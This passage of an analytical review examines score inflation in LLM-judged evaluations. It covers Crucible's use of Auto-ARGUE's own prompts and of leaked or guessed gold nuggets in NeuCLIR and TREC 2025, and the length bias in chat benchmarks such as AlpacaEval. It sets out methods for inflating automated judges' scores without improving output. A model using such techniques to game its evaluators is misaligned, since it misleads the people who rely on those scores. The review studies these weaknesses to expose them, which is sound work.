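The two papers on Crucible explain its lead over GINGER differently. *Insider Knowledge* attributes the lead to knowledge of the evaluation and presents it as evidence that the evaluation is flawed, while *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets* credits the design and presents the same numbers as evidence of a better system. All six people who wrote *Insider Knowledge* also co-wrote the other paper. The explanations are compatible, since people who knew the evaluation came up with the design. Several of them had helped to build Auto-ARGUE or organise the NeuCLIR task.

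GPTResearcher, a general open-source tool that passes the top documents to a model and asks for a report, had a recall of only 0.177. BulletPoints, an extractive system that was among the best in the NeuCLIR task, had a recall of 0.508. This was higher than Crucible's recall, though BulletPoints had lower citation support, at 0.835. Systems made for the task did better than systems made for something else, but this would be expected even without score inflation, because systems designed to write well-cited reports should produce better-cited ones.

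A fair test would start two teams from the same components, show the measures to only one of them, and have blind assessors grade both sets of reports. Without such a test, the result supports only the claim that building for an evaluation raises the score on it.

### Checking sentences before the judge sees them

The experiment with Auto-ARGUE's prompts is better controlled, because it compares Crucible with itself. Crucible can call the same functions in Auto-ARGUE's public code that the evaluator will call later. Between extraction and selection, Dietz and colleagues added up to three filters:

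- The citation filter asks whether the cited document supports the sentence.
- The sentence filter asks whether the sentence answers a system nugget.
- The passage filter asks whether the passage behind the sentence answers a system nugget.

Crucible discards any candidate that fails. The nugget filters use Crucible's own questions, since at this stage Crucible has the judge's prompts but not the gold nuggets.

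A filter's effect depends on the length of the report. Suppose Crucible has three candidate sentences about how many cases Bayer has lost, with confidence values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the 0.95 sentence fails the citation check. A short report has room for only one sentence on that question, so the 0.90 sentence replaces it. A long report would have included all three, so the filter only makes the report shorter.

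Auto-ARGUE scored the filtered reports higher on most measures. The citation filter raised citation support by 18% to 20%, and adding the passage filter brought the gain to between 24% and 33%. The nugget filters raised the share of relevant sentences by 3% to 7%, and nugget density by 11% in short reports, 33% in medium ones and 140% in long ones. Many of these gains were statistically significant in paired t-tests. Even so, Dietz and colleagues answer their question about prompts with a yes but report only a "weak signal".

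The 140% increase in density may not depend much on knowledge of the judge. A long report may contain 20 sentences that answer the same question. If a report has 120 sentences and covers 9 gold nuggets, its density is 9/120 = 0.075. If a filter removes 70 sentences and all 9 nuggets survive, density becomes 9/50 = 0.18, which is 140% higher. A reader would surely prefer the shorter report. Deleting sentences at random could also raise the density of such a repetitive report, but Dietz and colleagues don't report a comparison with random deletion.

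Filtering usually lowered nugget recall. A filter can only remove candidate sentences, and it sometimes removes one that would have earned credit, because a sentence that doesn't answer Crucible's question may still answer one of the evaluator's. Short reports are a partial exception because another sentence takes the place of a rejected one and may cover a gold nugget that the rejected one missed.

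Percentages also hide where the scores started. Citation support can't exceed 1, so a gain of 33% is only possible from a starting score of about 0.75 or less. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives absolute scores for short reports, with and without Auto-ARGUE's checks, for four ways of choosing the documents:

| Source of documents | Support without checks | Support with checks | Gain |
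|---|---|---|---|
| Documents behind the nuggets | 0.902 | 0.961 | 0.059 |
| Milco search model | 0.839 | 0.931 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3 search model | 0.892 | 0.959 | 0.067 |
| PLAID-X search model | 0.807 | 0.921 | 0.114 |

The weakest version gained the most, and the gap between the best and worst versions shrank from 0.095 to 0.040 after the checks. The checks may have removed bad citations from all four versions and left them about equally good. But the same numbers would appear if the remaining bad citations were ones that Auto-ARGUE can't detect, so we can't tell which explanation is right from its scores alone.

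It's also unclear how much the exact prompt matters. Any competent citation check might raise Auto-ARGUE's score, even with different wording and an unrelated model. If it raised the score just as much, developers wouldn't need to know the prompt, and keeping it secret would achieve little. Comparing the two kinds of check would take little effort, but neither paper on Crucible does so.

### Crucible at TREC 2025

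Dietz and colleagues entered versions of Crucible in several TREC 2025 tracks, which gave them new requests and, for some runs, human grades. In the RAGTIME track, which used Auto-ARGUE, they report that citation filtering raised support from 0.83 to 0.99. The filtered variants all scored between 0.97 and 0.99, with no detectable difference between them.

Dietz, Li and colleagues say in their TREC notebook, *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, that these scores are high "by design" because Crucible had filtered its sentences with the exact prompt the judge would use. (HLTCOE is the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence at Johns Hopkins University.) The notebook's scores are somewhat lower, at 0.778 without the filter and 0.912 to 0.925 for the four filtered variants, but the pattern is the same.

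When human assessors graded citations in the TREC 2025 RAG track, three Crucible variants scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The assessors could distinguish these variants, whereas Auto-ARGUE had given similar variants equally good scores. Dietz and colleagues conclude that they had exposed a vulnerability in the judge's prompt.

The contrast is suggestive at best, because the two tracks have different requests, documents and grading rules. As Upadhyay and colleagues describe, the RAG track's assessors looked only at the first document that a sentence cited. This does not affect Crucible, which cites one document per sentence. However, the RAG track's half credit for partial support does matter, because RAGTIME's human assessment gives none.

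The notebook also shows that all three graded variants, including the one that scored 0.59, had passed the citation filter. Nobody graded an unfiltered Crucible run by hand in that track. The increase from 0.59 to 0.69 came with the addition of the nugget filters. The further increase to 0.80 came from changing the extraction prompt to give the model only the question, without the expected answer. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model that already has the answer may write a sentence the document doesn't support.

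The change also lowered coverage of the track's nuggets from 0.541 to 0.481, so the reports had better citations but less of the content that assessors wanted. The variant that scored 0.59 was slightly below the track's median of 0.62, even though every citation in it had passed Auto-ARGUE's check.

### Human grades for the same RAGTIME runs

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* later provided the missing comparison by listing scores from both Auto-ARGUE and human assessors for the short reports, including three Crucible runs that differ only in their filters.

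TREC's *cru-ansR-bareconf-* (2025) describes a run that used no filter and relied on the model's confidence alone. TREC's *cru-ansR-conf-* (2025) describes a run that used the citation filter, and TREC's *cru-ansR-* (2025) describes one that used both the citation filter and the nugget filters. All three runs used the same model, extraction prompt, list of system nuggets and rule for choosing among the remaining sentences.

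| Filters | Support, Auto-ARGUE | Support, human | Nugget coverage, Auto-ARGUE | Nugget coverage, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 0.487 | 0.350 | 0.144 |
| Citation | 0.946 | 0.541 | 0.351 | 0.155 |
| Citation and nuggets | 0.940 | 0.549 | 0.339 | 0.157 |

The citation filter raised Auto-ARGUE's support score by 0.119 and the human score by 0.054, so the other 0.065, more than half of the gain, is score inflation. All the filters together raised the two scores by 0.113 and 0.062, so a little under half of that gain is inflation.

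These figures treat a point on Auto-ARGUE's scale as equal to a point on the assessors' scale. That is debatable because the assessors were much stricter, counting a sentence as supported only if the document backed all of it. Relative to the starting scores, the citation filter's gains are much closer, at 14% under Auto-ARGUE and 11% under the assessors. One could reasonably argue that the assessors saw nearly the same improvement from a lower starting score.

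Most of the gap between Auto-ARGUE's scores and the assessors' existed before filtering. Auto-ARGUE scored the unfiltered run 0.34 higher than the assessors did, and the citation filter widened the gap to about 0.41. Auto-ARGUE also scored other teams' runs much higher than the assessors did. The organisers' baseline, for instance, scored 0.771 under Auto-ARGUE and 0.550 under the assessors.

Nugget coverage, by contrast, showed no inflation. The human score rose slightly with each set of filters, while Auto-ARGUE's score barely changed or fell, so the judge may have missed a small improvement. Better citations can raise coverage because a nugget counts as covered only if the citations support the sentence that contains it.

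The human scores also show that Auto-ARGUE's support score can no longer distinguish between runs that use the citation filter. Eight such Crucible runs in the results table have support scores from both Auto-ARGUE and human assessors. Auto-ARGUE's scores ranged from 0.920 to 0.961, while the assessors' ranged from 0.524 to 0.643, a range almost three times as wide. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, the two rankings agree on 12 and disagree on 15, with one tie in Auto-ARGUE's scores. The run that the assessors scored highest ranked seventh under Auto-ARGUE. Many of these differences are tiny, so the exact order means little, but Auto-ARGUE's support score would not help a developer choose among these eight runs.

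The new scores, however, weaken the contrast between the RAGTIME and RAG tracks. Three Crucible variants scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80 in the RAG track, while the assessors gave their RAGTIME counterparts 0.541, 0.549 and 0.559. The order is the same, but the RAGTIME scores are almost equal. Auto-ARGUE's equal ratings for these variants on RAGTIME were therefore not far off. The differences it missed there were mostly between variants that used different search models.

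The human data also has a serious problem. Assessors were supposed to provide 25,032 citation labels, but because of an error in distributing the work, they provided only 17,071. GPT-5 Mini supplied the other 7,961, or about 32%. On a balanced sample of 1,000 human labels, its precision and recall were both about 0.81.

GPT-5 Mini was also very strict. The ranking of runs by support would have been almost the same as the published one (tau of 0.91) if every missing label had been "not supported", but tau would have been only 0.48 if they had all been "supported". A run with an unusual number of missing labels could therefore have a misleading score. The human gain of 0.054 from the citation filter also comes from a single pair of runs without error bars, so it suggests that the improvement is partly real but doesn't reliably measure how much.

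Even with that uncertainty, the human scores make it hard to accept that citation is nearly a solved problem. Assessors scored no run in the RAGTIME track's multilingual task above 0.643, although the track's organisers conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. After Crucible scored 0.90 and 0.96, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* suggested that either citation is nearly solved or the field needs a more precise way to evaluate it. The second explanation seems more likely.

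### Better questions and small gains

The TREC 2025 entries also tested the list of system nuggets. In RAGTIME, ranking the questions with Crucible's classifier gave a nugget recall of 0.33 under Auto-ARGUE, significantly higher than the 0.27 from a simpler ranking by how many documents had prompted each question. Dietz and colleagues conclude that the quality of the nugget list matters more to a report's score than any other part of the system.

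The classifier was trained on the NeuCLIR 2024 data to recognise questions that paraphrase an assessor's question. The RAGTIME organisers had offered that data for development, so using it was within the rules, but the classifier also learned from it what assessors tend to ask. Some of the gain is probably real, because an assessor's questions are meant to reflect what the requester wants, but the same training also helps the system guess the gold list.

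The training data also matters for the comparison with GINGER. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets* describes a similar classifier in the version of Crucible that Dietz and colleagues tested on NeuCLIR 2024, but doesn't say what data they trained the classifier on. If they trained and tested on the same 19 requests, Crucible had indirect help from the gold nuggets, which explains part of its lead over GINGER. The comparison of Crucible with and without filters would be less affected, because both versions use the same nugget list.

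The nugget filters had mixed results. In the notebook results for RAGTIME, the two Crucible runs with the best Auto-ARGUE coverage, at 0.348 and 0.342, did not use the filters, while the matching run with them scored 0.331. The NeuCLIR experiments showed the same loss of recall. If Crucible's questions differ from the assessors', restricting sentences to Crucible's questions makes the mismatch worse.

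DRAGUN, another TREC 2025 track, asks for a report that helps a reader judge whether a news article is trustworthy. Its "support" score measures how much of an assessor-written rubric the report covers, not how well citations support its claims. Adding the nugget filters to the citation filter raised this score from 0.166 to 0.173, which was not a significant gain. The score for contradicting the rubric, where lower is better, fell from 0.025 to 0.009. Both versions had higher support scores than the median system, which scored 0.108.

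DRAGUN also scored the questions in a separate task. Some articles had both good questions and a good report, but Dietz and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two scores. This counts slightly against the idea that everything else depends on the question list, although reports in this track had their own rubric and the team used a different procedure to generate the questions.

### Whether readers gain from the filter

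There is a good case for using the citation filter anyway. It checks whether a document supports a sentence, as a careful editor would. The human scores in RAGTIME rose when Crucible used it. Leaving it out to avoid circularity would probably make the experiment cleaner but give readers worse citations.

*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that Auto-ARGUE's checks cut citation errors by 60%, with the share of citations that Auto-ARGUE rejected falling from 0.098 to 0.039. After inspecting the results by hand, however, the team concluded that the original citations had not been wrong. The checks favoured sentences whose support was easy to find in the cited passage. If that is right, Auto-ARGUE had been counting correct citations as errors, and much of the 60% reduction came from avoiding the judge's mistakes. Readers can still check claims more easily,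 but the reports are not 60% more accurate.

Dietz and colleagues also compared two finished reports on the Bayer lawsuits, one written by plain Crucible and the other by a version that had both the judge's prompts and the gold nuggets. The team was divided over which contained more relevant facts. Some valued the plain report for its range of figures on pending cases, lost cases and settlements. The second report named the parties more clearly, and one team member found its citations more faithful and was less suspicious of errors in it.

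This is thin evidence that future systems should adopt citation filtering, though Dietz and colleagues take it as a clear indication that they should. The comparison covers one request, the people who built the system judged the reports, and the second report differed from the first in its nuggets as well as its filters. The comparison does give a sense of the scale of score inflation. Auto-ARGUE gave near-perfect scores to reports of the second kind, but a group of experts who read one closely couldn't agree that it contained more useful information than the first.

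A later version of Crucible suggests that developers may not need the judge's prompt to get high citation support. In *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, Dietz and Yang switched from Llama to gpt-oss-120b and left out the checks because of their circularity with Auto-ARGUE. Auto-ARGUE gave the reports a support score of 0.684 when the model condensed each passage into a new sentence, and 0.965 when Crucible copied the passage word for word. Copying also raised nugget coverage from 0.425 to 0.470, because the passages contained facts that the condensed sentences had left out.

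A high score from copying sentences out of documents is easier to believe than the same score from a filter, because a document plainly supports a sentence copied from it. But copying is crude, and a string of quotations may be tiresome to read.

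## Writing to a known or guessed nugget list

Crucible's filters tested its sentences against questions that Crucible had generated. In another experiment on the NeuCLIR requests, Dietz and colleagues replaced those questions with the gold nuggets that Auto-ARGUE would later use for scoring, to represent the most extreme case of a leak. A system might partly approach this case without a leak if a language model can predict what an assessor will ask.

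### Crucible with the gold nuggets

With the rest of the procedure unchanged, nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When Crucible also filtered its sentences with Auto-ARGUE's prompts, it could reach 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures.

Knowing the list doesn't seem to be enough for near-perfect recall. Crucible's short reports had a recall of about 0.43 in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and a gain of 44% to 59% would raise that to roughly 0.62 to 0.68. The filters presumably account for the rest of the increase, even though they usually lowered recall when Crucible used its own questions. In that setup, a sentence had to pass the filter on Crucible's question, but the judge scored it on a different one. With the gold nuggets, the filter and the judge use the same question, model and prompt.

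Suppose a request has 12 gold nuggets and the report has room for one sentence on each. For eight of them, Crucible's most confident sentence satisfies the judge, so recall is 8/12 = 0.67. For the other four, the filter rejects the first choice and Crucible tries other candidates until one passes, which raises recall to 12/12. In practice a few nuggets still fail, and Dietz and colleagues note that the judge's model is somewhat random, so it can reject a sentence it accepted earlier.

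If recall and density are both about 0.98 for the same reports, those reports have about one sentence per gold nugget and are close to a list of the nuggets with citations.

It's a little surprising that Crucible found nearly all the answers, because it normally works from 20 documents per request, while assessors could draw on relevant documents from a collection of ten million. Either those 20 documents answer almost every gold question, or the model sometimes copied the answer from the nugget and cited a document that doesn't quite support it. The team suspected the same problem in its TREC 2025 runs, and Auto-ARGUE's citation check may be too lenient to catch it.

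Dietz and colleagues write that the scores are not real achievements but artifacts of insider knowledge, though the experiment had no blind human assessment of the reports. By their own criterion, a probe reveals a vulnerability if it raises the judge's scores a lot without raising manual scores, and they have only the judge's scores. The team also read two Bayer reports informally and was divided over them. When they inspected sentences by hand, they found that the sentences did cover the nuggets, so the higher recall isn't simply a mistake by the judge.

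### Two questions about Roundup

The Bayer request shows how a system can earn credit for gold nuggets it has never seen. In its sentence about the lawsuits, Crucible wrote that Bayer had lost three cases in which the complainant alleged that Roundup contained glyphosate, a carcinogen.

The number answers Crucible's own question, and the rest of the sentence answers a gold nugget about what the lawsuits allege. If Crucible had stopped after the number, the sentence would have been just as true and well sourced but would have missed that nugget. Dietz and colleagues expect such overlap to be common, because both lists break the same broad topic into concrete pieces and a document that answers one question tends to mention the answers to others.

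The credit is rather generous. Glyphosate was Roundup's declared active ingredient, so its presence was hardly in dispute. The lawsuits alleged that it caused cancer, which the sentence only implies. A yes/no check gives the sentence as much credit as one that states the allegation explicitly.

Crucible guessed outright the gold nugget about how much Bayer had to pay Dewayne Johnson because it favours questions that many documents prompt. Johnson's lawsuit was the first of its kind to go to trial, so news stories about Roundup often mention the award. An assessor who reads the same stories would naturally pick that nugget too.

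Sometimes a person and a model choose the same fact because it is important and a reader would want it in the report, so a guessed nugget is not always a sign of a problem.

### Is it inflation if the reader wants those facts?

One could argue that none of this is inflation. If the gold nuggets are what the requester needs to know, a report that covers all of them is better than one that covers half, and Crucible scored higher because it wrote a better report.

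This argument assumes that the list captures what the requester needs. Assessors wrote the nuggets with the requester's background in mind, so the list must be at least roughly right. But *DoGMaTiQ* describes the choice of nuggets as inherently subjective, and compares scoring a system on several requests to drawing samples from a larger population of valid nuggets. On that view, a gold list is a sample of the facts worth reporting, and a system that knows the sample can score well on it without covering more of the other facts.

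Suppose 40 facts are worth including in a report on the lawsuits. The assessor listed 12 of them as gold nuggets, and a report has room for 20 facts. A system that picks 20 of the 40 at random will cover six gold nuggets on average, for a recall of 0.5. A system with the list can cover all 12 and add eight other facts, for a recall of 1.0. Both reports contain 20 worthwhile facts, so the reader gains from the second only to the extent that the six extra nuggets matter more than the six facts they displaced.

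Listed nuggets probably do matter more than unlisted facts, since assessors don't choose at random. But Pradeep and colleagues report that in the TREC 2024 RAG track, only about 60% of the nuggets on lists that people wrote or edited were labeled "vital". The rest were worth having but not necessary, and it's not obvious that replacing an unlisted fact with one of them helps anyone.

The argument also holds only if a system can write to the list without making the report worse in other ways. A report that devotes every sentence to a listed question may not explain how the facts fit together, and ARGUE doesn't measure whether it does.

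Even if we grant all of this, and every one of the 19 reports really is better, the score is still a misleading estimate of how good Crucible is. Deciding what belongs in a report is a large part of writing one, and with the gold list, Crucible didn't have to do it. People run a benchmark to learn how a system will do on requests that aren't in it. Nobody has written gold nuggets for those requests, so Crucible would have to go back to its own questions, and its recall would presumably fall back towards 0.43.

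A score of 0.98 might be a fair estimate of performance on a task closer to question answering than to report writing, where the requester knows exactly which questions they want answered and puts them in the request. A system that finds a cited answer to each question would be very useful.

So the gain can be real for the 19 requests and still be almost no evidence of how well Crucible would do on a twentieth. This also makes the inflation hard to detect. Blind assessors who graded the reports with the same gold nuggets would probably confirm much of the gain in recall, because the sentences do answer the questions. To detect the inflation, they would need to judge the reports without the list, or with nuggets that Crucible hadn't seen, as in the withheld-nugget test described in a later section.

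### When a model can guess the secret

Hiding the gold nuggets would prevent a direct leak, but Dietz and colleagues point out in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that a language model can still guess them. They call this problem "predictable secrets", and it also applies to hidden human labels and rubrics. It can happen in good faith, when a developer asks a model what a good answer should contain. They see a predictable secret as a sign that the test points are too simple or follow an obvious pattern, and they consider labels that a model generated or structured especially at risk.

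They propose to measure how guessable a secret is by having a model predict it, or by computing its likelihood per token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An evaluator can therefore give the model a request followed by a gold nugget, and calculate how likely the model was to produce that nugget. The chance of producing a ten-token nugget is about 1 in 1,000 if each token has a probability of 0.5, and 1 in 10 billion if each has a probability of 0.1.

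Much of a question's wording is predictable from ordinary English, so an evaluator should compare the question's likelihood after the right request with its likelihood after an unrelated one. A low likelihood doesn't prove that a nugget is safe. A model may be nearly certain to ask how much Bayer had to pay Johnson but give any particular wording a tiny probability, because there are many ways to ask it. For nuggets, it seems better to have the model write its own list and compare it with the judge's list by meaning.

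Their other test measures how much the ranking changes when the evaluator replaces the human secret with the predicted one and scores all the systems again.

*DoGMaTiQ* in effect ran this second test, though for a different purpose. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write question-and-answer nuggets from retrieved documents for the 16 assessed RAGTIME requests, and a classifier pick the best 20 for each. Auto-ARGUE then scored 59 runs, once with these nuggets and once with the human ones. The two rankings had a tau of 0.734, so they ordered about 13% of run pairs differently.

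With the same LLM judge, the machine-written nuggets reached a tau of 0.505 against the fully manual ranking, in which people also did the matching, compared with 0.578 for the human nuggets. Most of the agreement therefore remained when machine-written nuggets replaced the human ones.

*DoGMaTiQ* presents this as good news for anyone who wants a cheap evaluation, but it's less welcome to anyone who relies on the list being secret. The classifier, trained on examples of human-written nuggets, made a large difference. When 20 nuggets were picked at random from the same candidates, the resulting ranking had a tau of only 0.591 with the ranking from human nuggets, so part of what assessors look for appears to be learnable.

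But a stable ranking doesn't show that the model guessed the nuggets. Two history exams with no questions in common could rank a class in nearly the same order, because the better students know more history. *DoGMaTiQ* also found that scores on individual requests varied widely between the two lists even though the averages agreed.

### When the system and the evaluator guess alike

When Llama instead of Claude wrote the candidate nuggets, tau between the resulting ranking and the ranking from human nuggets fell from 0.734 to 0.319. Ten of the 59 runs came from Crucible, which also used Llama. These runs formed a separate cluster in a plot of the scores, and they scored much higher relative to the other runs with Llama's nuggets than with human ones. *DoGMaTiQ* attributes most of the drop in tau to circularity.

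The mechanism is plausible because Crucible and *DoGMaTiQ* come from overlapping teams and generate and select their nuggets in much the same way. When both used the same model, Crucible was writing its reports to a list much like the one used to score them, even though no gold nuggets had leaked.

*DoGMaTiQ* says the Claude version prevents this because its nuggets are grounded in documents and it uses a different model family. The Llama version's nuggets are also grounded in documents, so only the change of model can explain the difference between the two versions. *DoGMaTiQ* expects that a Crucible running on Claude would produce a similar cluster under Claude's nuggets, but does not test this.

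I doubt that circularity explains the whole drop, however.

Limiting the comparison to 12 runs, one from each team, should remove most of the Crucible runs. Tau for the Llama nuggets recovered to 0.485 on this smaller set, but tau for the Claude nuggets was 0.748. Llama's questions also tended to be less tailored to the requester, which may account for some of the remaining gap. Against the fully manual ranking of all 59 runs, the two versions tied at 0.505, although Llama's was worse at ordering the best runs.

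### Nuggets from the query alone

A developer may not need documents to make a useful list. In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making nuggets for an automatic judge, with a limit of 20 per request. They wanted short lists that could still tell the best systems apart, which generic questions can't do when every good system answers them.

The simplest method, QueryOnlyNugget, gives the model the request and prompts it for questions that a good response should answer. GroundedNugget also gives it the systems' answers one at a time, starting with the best.

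Dietz and colleagues propose PrefNugget, a method that creates nugget questions from pairs of answers. An LLM judge compares each answer with four from other systems and ranks the answers by wins minus losses. The model then reads a winner and a loser and writes a question that the winner handles much better. It adds at most one question per pair and stops at 20 questions or 100 pairs. For a request about the rising demand for avocados, one nugget is the question of how many litres of water it takes to grow an avocado in Morocco.

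A model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded every answer from 0 to 5 on each nugget. An answer's score was either its average grade or its highest single grade. Dietz and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with the official human ones from three TREC 2025 tracks:

| Track | Runs | Assessed requests | Closest to the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 51 | 22 | PrefNugget on coverage of subtopics, all lists combined on vital nuggets |
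| RAGTIME | 59 | 16 | All methods did well, all lists combined slightly ahead |
| DRAGUN | 28 | 30 | PrefNugget, with ties allowed in the comparisons |

Dietz and colleagues put the worst method at a tau of about 0.6 and the best at about 0.8, so the worst orders 20% of pairs wrongly and the best 10%. They treat differences below 0.05 as insignificant.

QueryOnlyNugget did surprisingly well except on DRAGUN, and even five of its questions often seemed enough. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the test collections may be so easy that a model can tell what matters without retrieving anything, or that the organisers may have used language models to help develop the topics. They rule out the possibility that the model was trained on the test data, because the collections are newer than the model.

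Neither explanation shows that the model predicted the gold nuggets. If a collection is easy, a strong system will give good answers to almost any sensible set of questions, so the rankings will agree even if the lists differ. Human lists for RAGTIME generally have 10 to 30 nuggets, so a generated list of five questions that each match one nugget would cover at most half of them. Scoring by the highest grade makes agreement between rankings even weaker evidence that the lists match, because an answer then needs to do well on only one question.

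Help from a language model could make a gold list easier to guess, depending on what the model did. It might have suggested a topic but had no part in the nuggets. The query-only method worked well on RAGTIME, where assessors made the nuggets. The RAG track is a better candidate for this effect, since GPT-4.1 merged the track's draft nuggets, but showing that a model had predicted them would require comparing the lists question by question, whereas *Too Many Questions* compares rankings.

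The failure on DRAGUN suggests that some requests are harder to anticipate. The questions a reader should ask about a news article depend on who published it and what it claims, and a model may not know much about either. This explanation is a guess, because DRAGUN also has a different rubric and fewer runs than the other tracks.

PrefNugget's questions are probably harder to guess from the request, since few people would think to ask about Moroccan avocados, for example. But the questions come from answers that an LLM judge preferred, so the method may be more open to systems that write similar answers, which could cover the questions without trying to.

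*Too Many Questions* also shows that a nugget score can miss citation quality. On RAGTIME, PrefNugget scores correlated with human scores for nugget coverage (tau = 0.70) but not with those for citation support (tau = −0.01). A system could follow such a list closely and cite badly, and its score would not reflect the bad citations.

### How much the lists overlap

Direct comparisons of human-written and machine-written nuggets are scarce. Dietz, Li and colleagues list recovering the gold nuggets among the things Crucible lets them study. Crucible's recall of 0.33 in RAGTIME measures this recovery only indirectly, because a report can miss a nugget that Crucible guessed correctly or cover one that Crucible didn't guess.

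*DoGMaTiQ* compares human and machine-written nuggets for one NeuCLIR request, about the Murchison meteorite. It pairs each of the ten human nuggets with the most similar machine-written one and judges only two pairs to be clear matches. In one of these, both questions are about where the meteorite landed. The questions in the other eight pairs are on related topics. For example, the assessor asked how heavy the meteorite was, and the closest machine-written question was about how many ancient dust particles researchers had extracted from it.

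The automatic similarity scores did not reliably identify matching questions. The two clear matches scored 0.732 and 0.745 out of 1. The highest score, 0.874, went to two questions that both mention the discovery of sugars, but one is about the method researchers used and the other is about what the discovery indicates about the origin of life. An overlap study that counted every pair above some threshold would have got this request wrong, because any threshold low enough to include the two clear matches would also include this pair.

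Two out of ten is a low rate, but it comes from a single request and understates how much a guessed list can help. In another pair, one question asks which sugars the meteorite contained and the other asks which organic compounds it contained. *DoGMaTiQ* says their answers are the same but doesn't count the pair as a clear match. A sentence written for one would satisfy the other, much as Crucible's sentence about lost cases satisfied the question about allegations.

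Overlap should be greater when editors start from a model's draft. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests testing for this kind of influence by comparing labels people made alone with labels they made by checking a model's. Data from the TREC 2024 RAG track allow a rough version of this test. Pradeep and colleagues had NIST assessors edit GPT-4o's draft nuggets for 36 queries and write nuggets from scratch for 20 others. In both cases, people matched the nuggets to the answers.

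On the main measure, the fully automatic method's ranking had a tau of 0.887 with the ranking from edited nuggets and 0.727 with the ranking from handwritten nuggets. Part of the difference arises because fewer queries had handwritten nuggets. With only 20 of the edited queries, tau was 0.826. Pradeep and colleagues say the remaining gap of about 0.10 may be because the draft anchored the editors, but it could also come from differences between the queries, since no query had both kinds of list.

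The editors spent about an hour on each query, compared with two and a half hours for a list written from scratch, and cut a draft of 30 nuggets to about 14 on average. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the editors didn't simply approve the drafts. That seems right, but an editor can carefully delete half of a list and still not add a fact the model overlooked.

The lengths of the nuggets are weak evidence that editors kept some of the drafts' content. Edited nuggets averaged 7.0 tokens, close to the 6.8 of the automatic nuggets for the same queries, while handwritten ones averaged 8.5, against 7.2 for the automatic ones. But an editor could write a new nugget in the style of the draft, and Pradeep and colleagues describe the lengths as fairly consistent.

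They also found that starting from a draft did not noticeably improve agreement between people and GPT-4o on which answers contained which nuggets. This suggests that seeing the model's draft doesn't make assessors think like the model in general, but it doesn't show whether they kept the model's choice of facts, which a system would need to guess. Counting how many draft nuggets survive editing, and how many of the final nuggets a different model can produce from the same documents, would test this much better than any of these correlations.

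## Length, style and constant answers in chat benchmarks

In benchmarks for chat assistants, the judge scores answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, using general instructions, so there is no nugget list to leak or guess. A developer can still learn which kinds of answers score well, and can read the judge's template, the fixed text into which the benchmark inserts each question and answer.

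Three of these benchmarks are widely used. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with one follow-up each. GPT-4 grades every reply from 1 to 10, and a system's score is its mean grade over the 160 replies.

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. For each instruction, it gives the probability that it prefers the system's answer to the reference. The win rate is the mean of these probabilities, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself.

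*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users question two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer. It then compares the system's answer with one from an older GPT-4 and rates which is better, and by how much, on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, and the final score is an estimated win rate.

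The case for these judges is much the same as that for UMBRELA. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

### Asking for a longer answer

An early test suggested that better judges would not favor padded answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 insert a reworded copy of the list above the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, but GPT-4 did so in only two.

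Padding that crude is easy to spot, however. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, simply told chat models to answer in as much detail as possible, or to be as concise as they could without losing necessary information. These are some of the win rates, in percent, before and after a correction for length:

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
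|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

One added instruction raised GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 64.3%. The instruction also moved Claude 2.1 from behind Mixtral without the instruction to well ahead of it.

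The correction comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ · tanh(d/s) + instruction)

The model term measures the system's quality relative to the reference model, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much length matters for this system. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional paragraph has less effect. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

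Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, φ is 1, and the system's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so length accounts for 19 points in this regression.

For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction shrank the score gap between concise and verbose answers from 41.4 points to 9.7. It did less for some other models. Claude 2.1 still gained 5.0 points from verbosity, compared with 8.7 before. Its loss from being concise grew slightly, from 6.5 points to 7.1, but shrank as a share of its score, which was higher after the correction. Concise answers may also be worse answers, in which case they should score lower.

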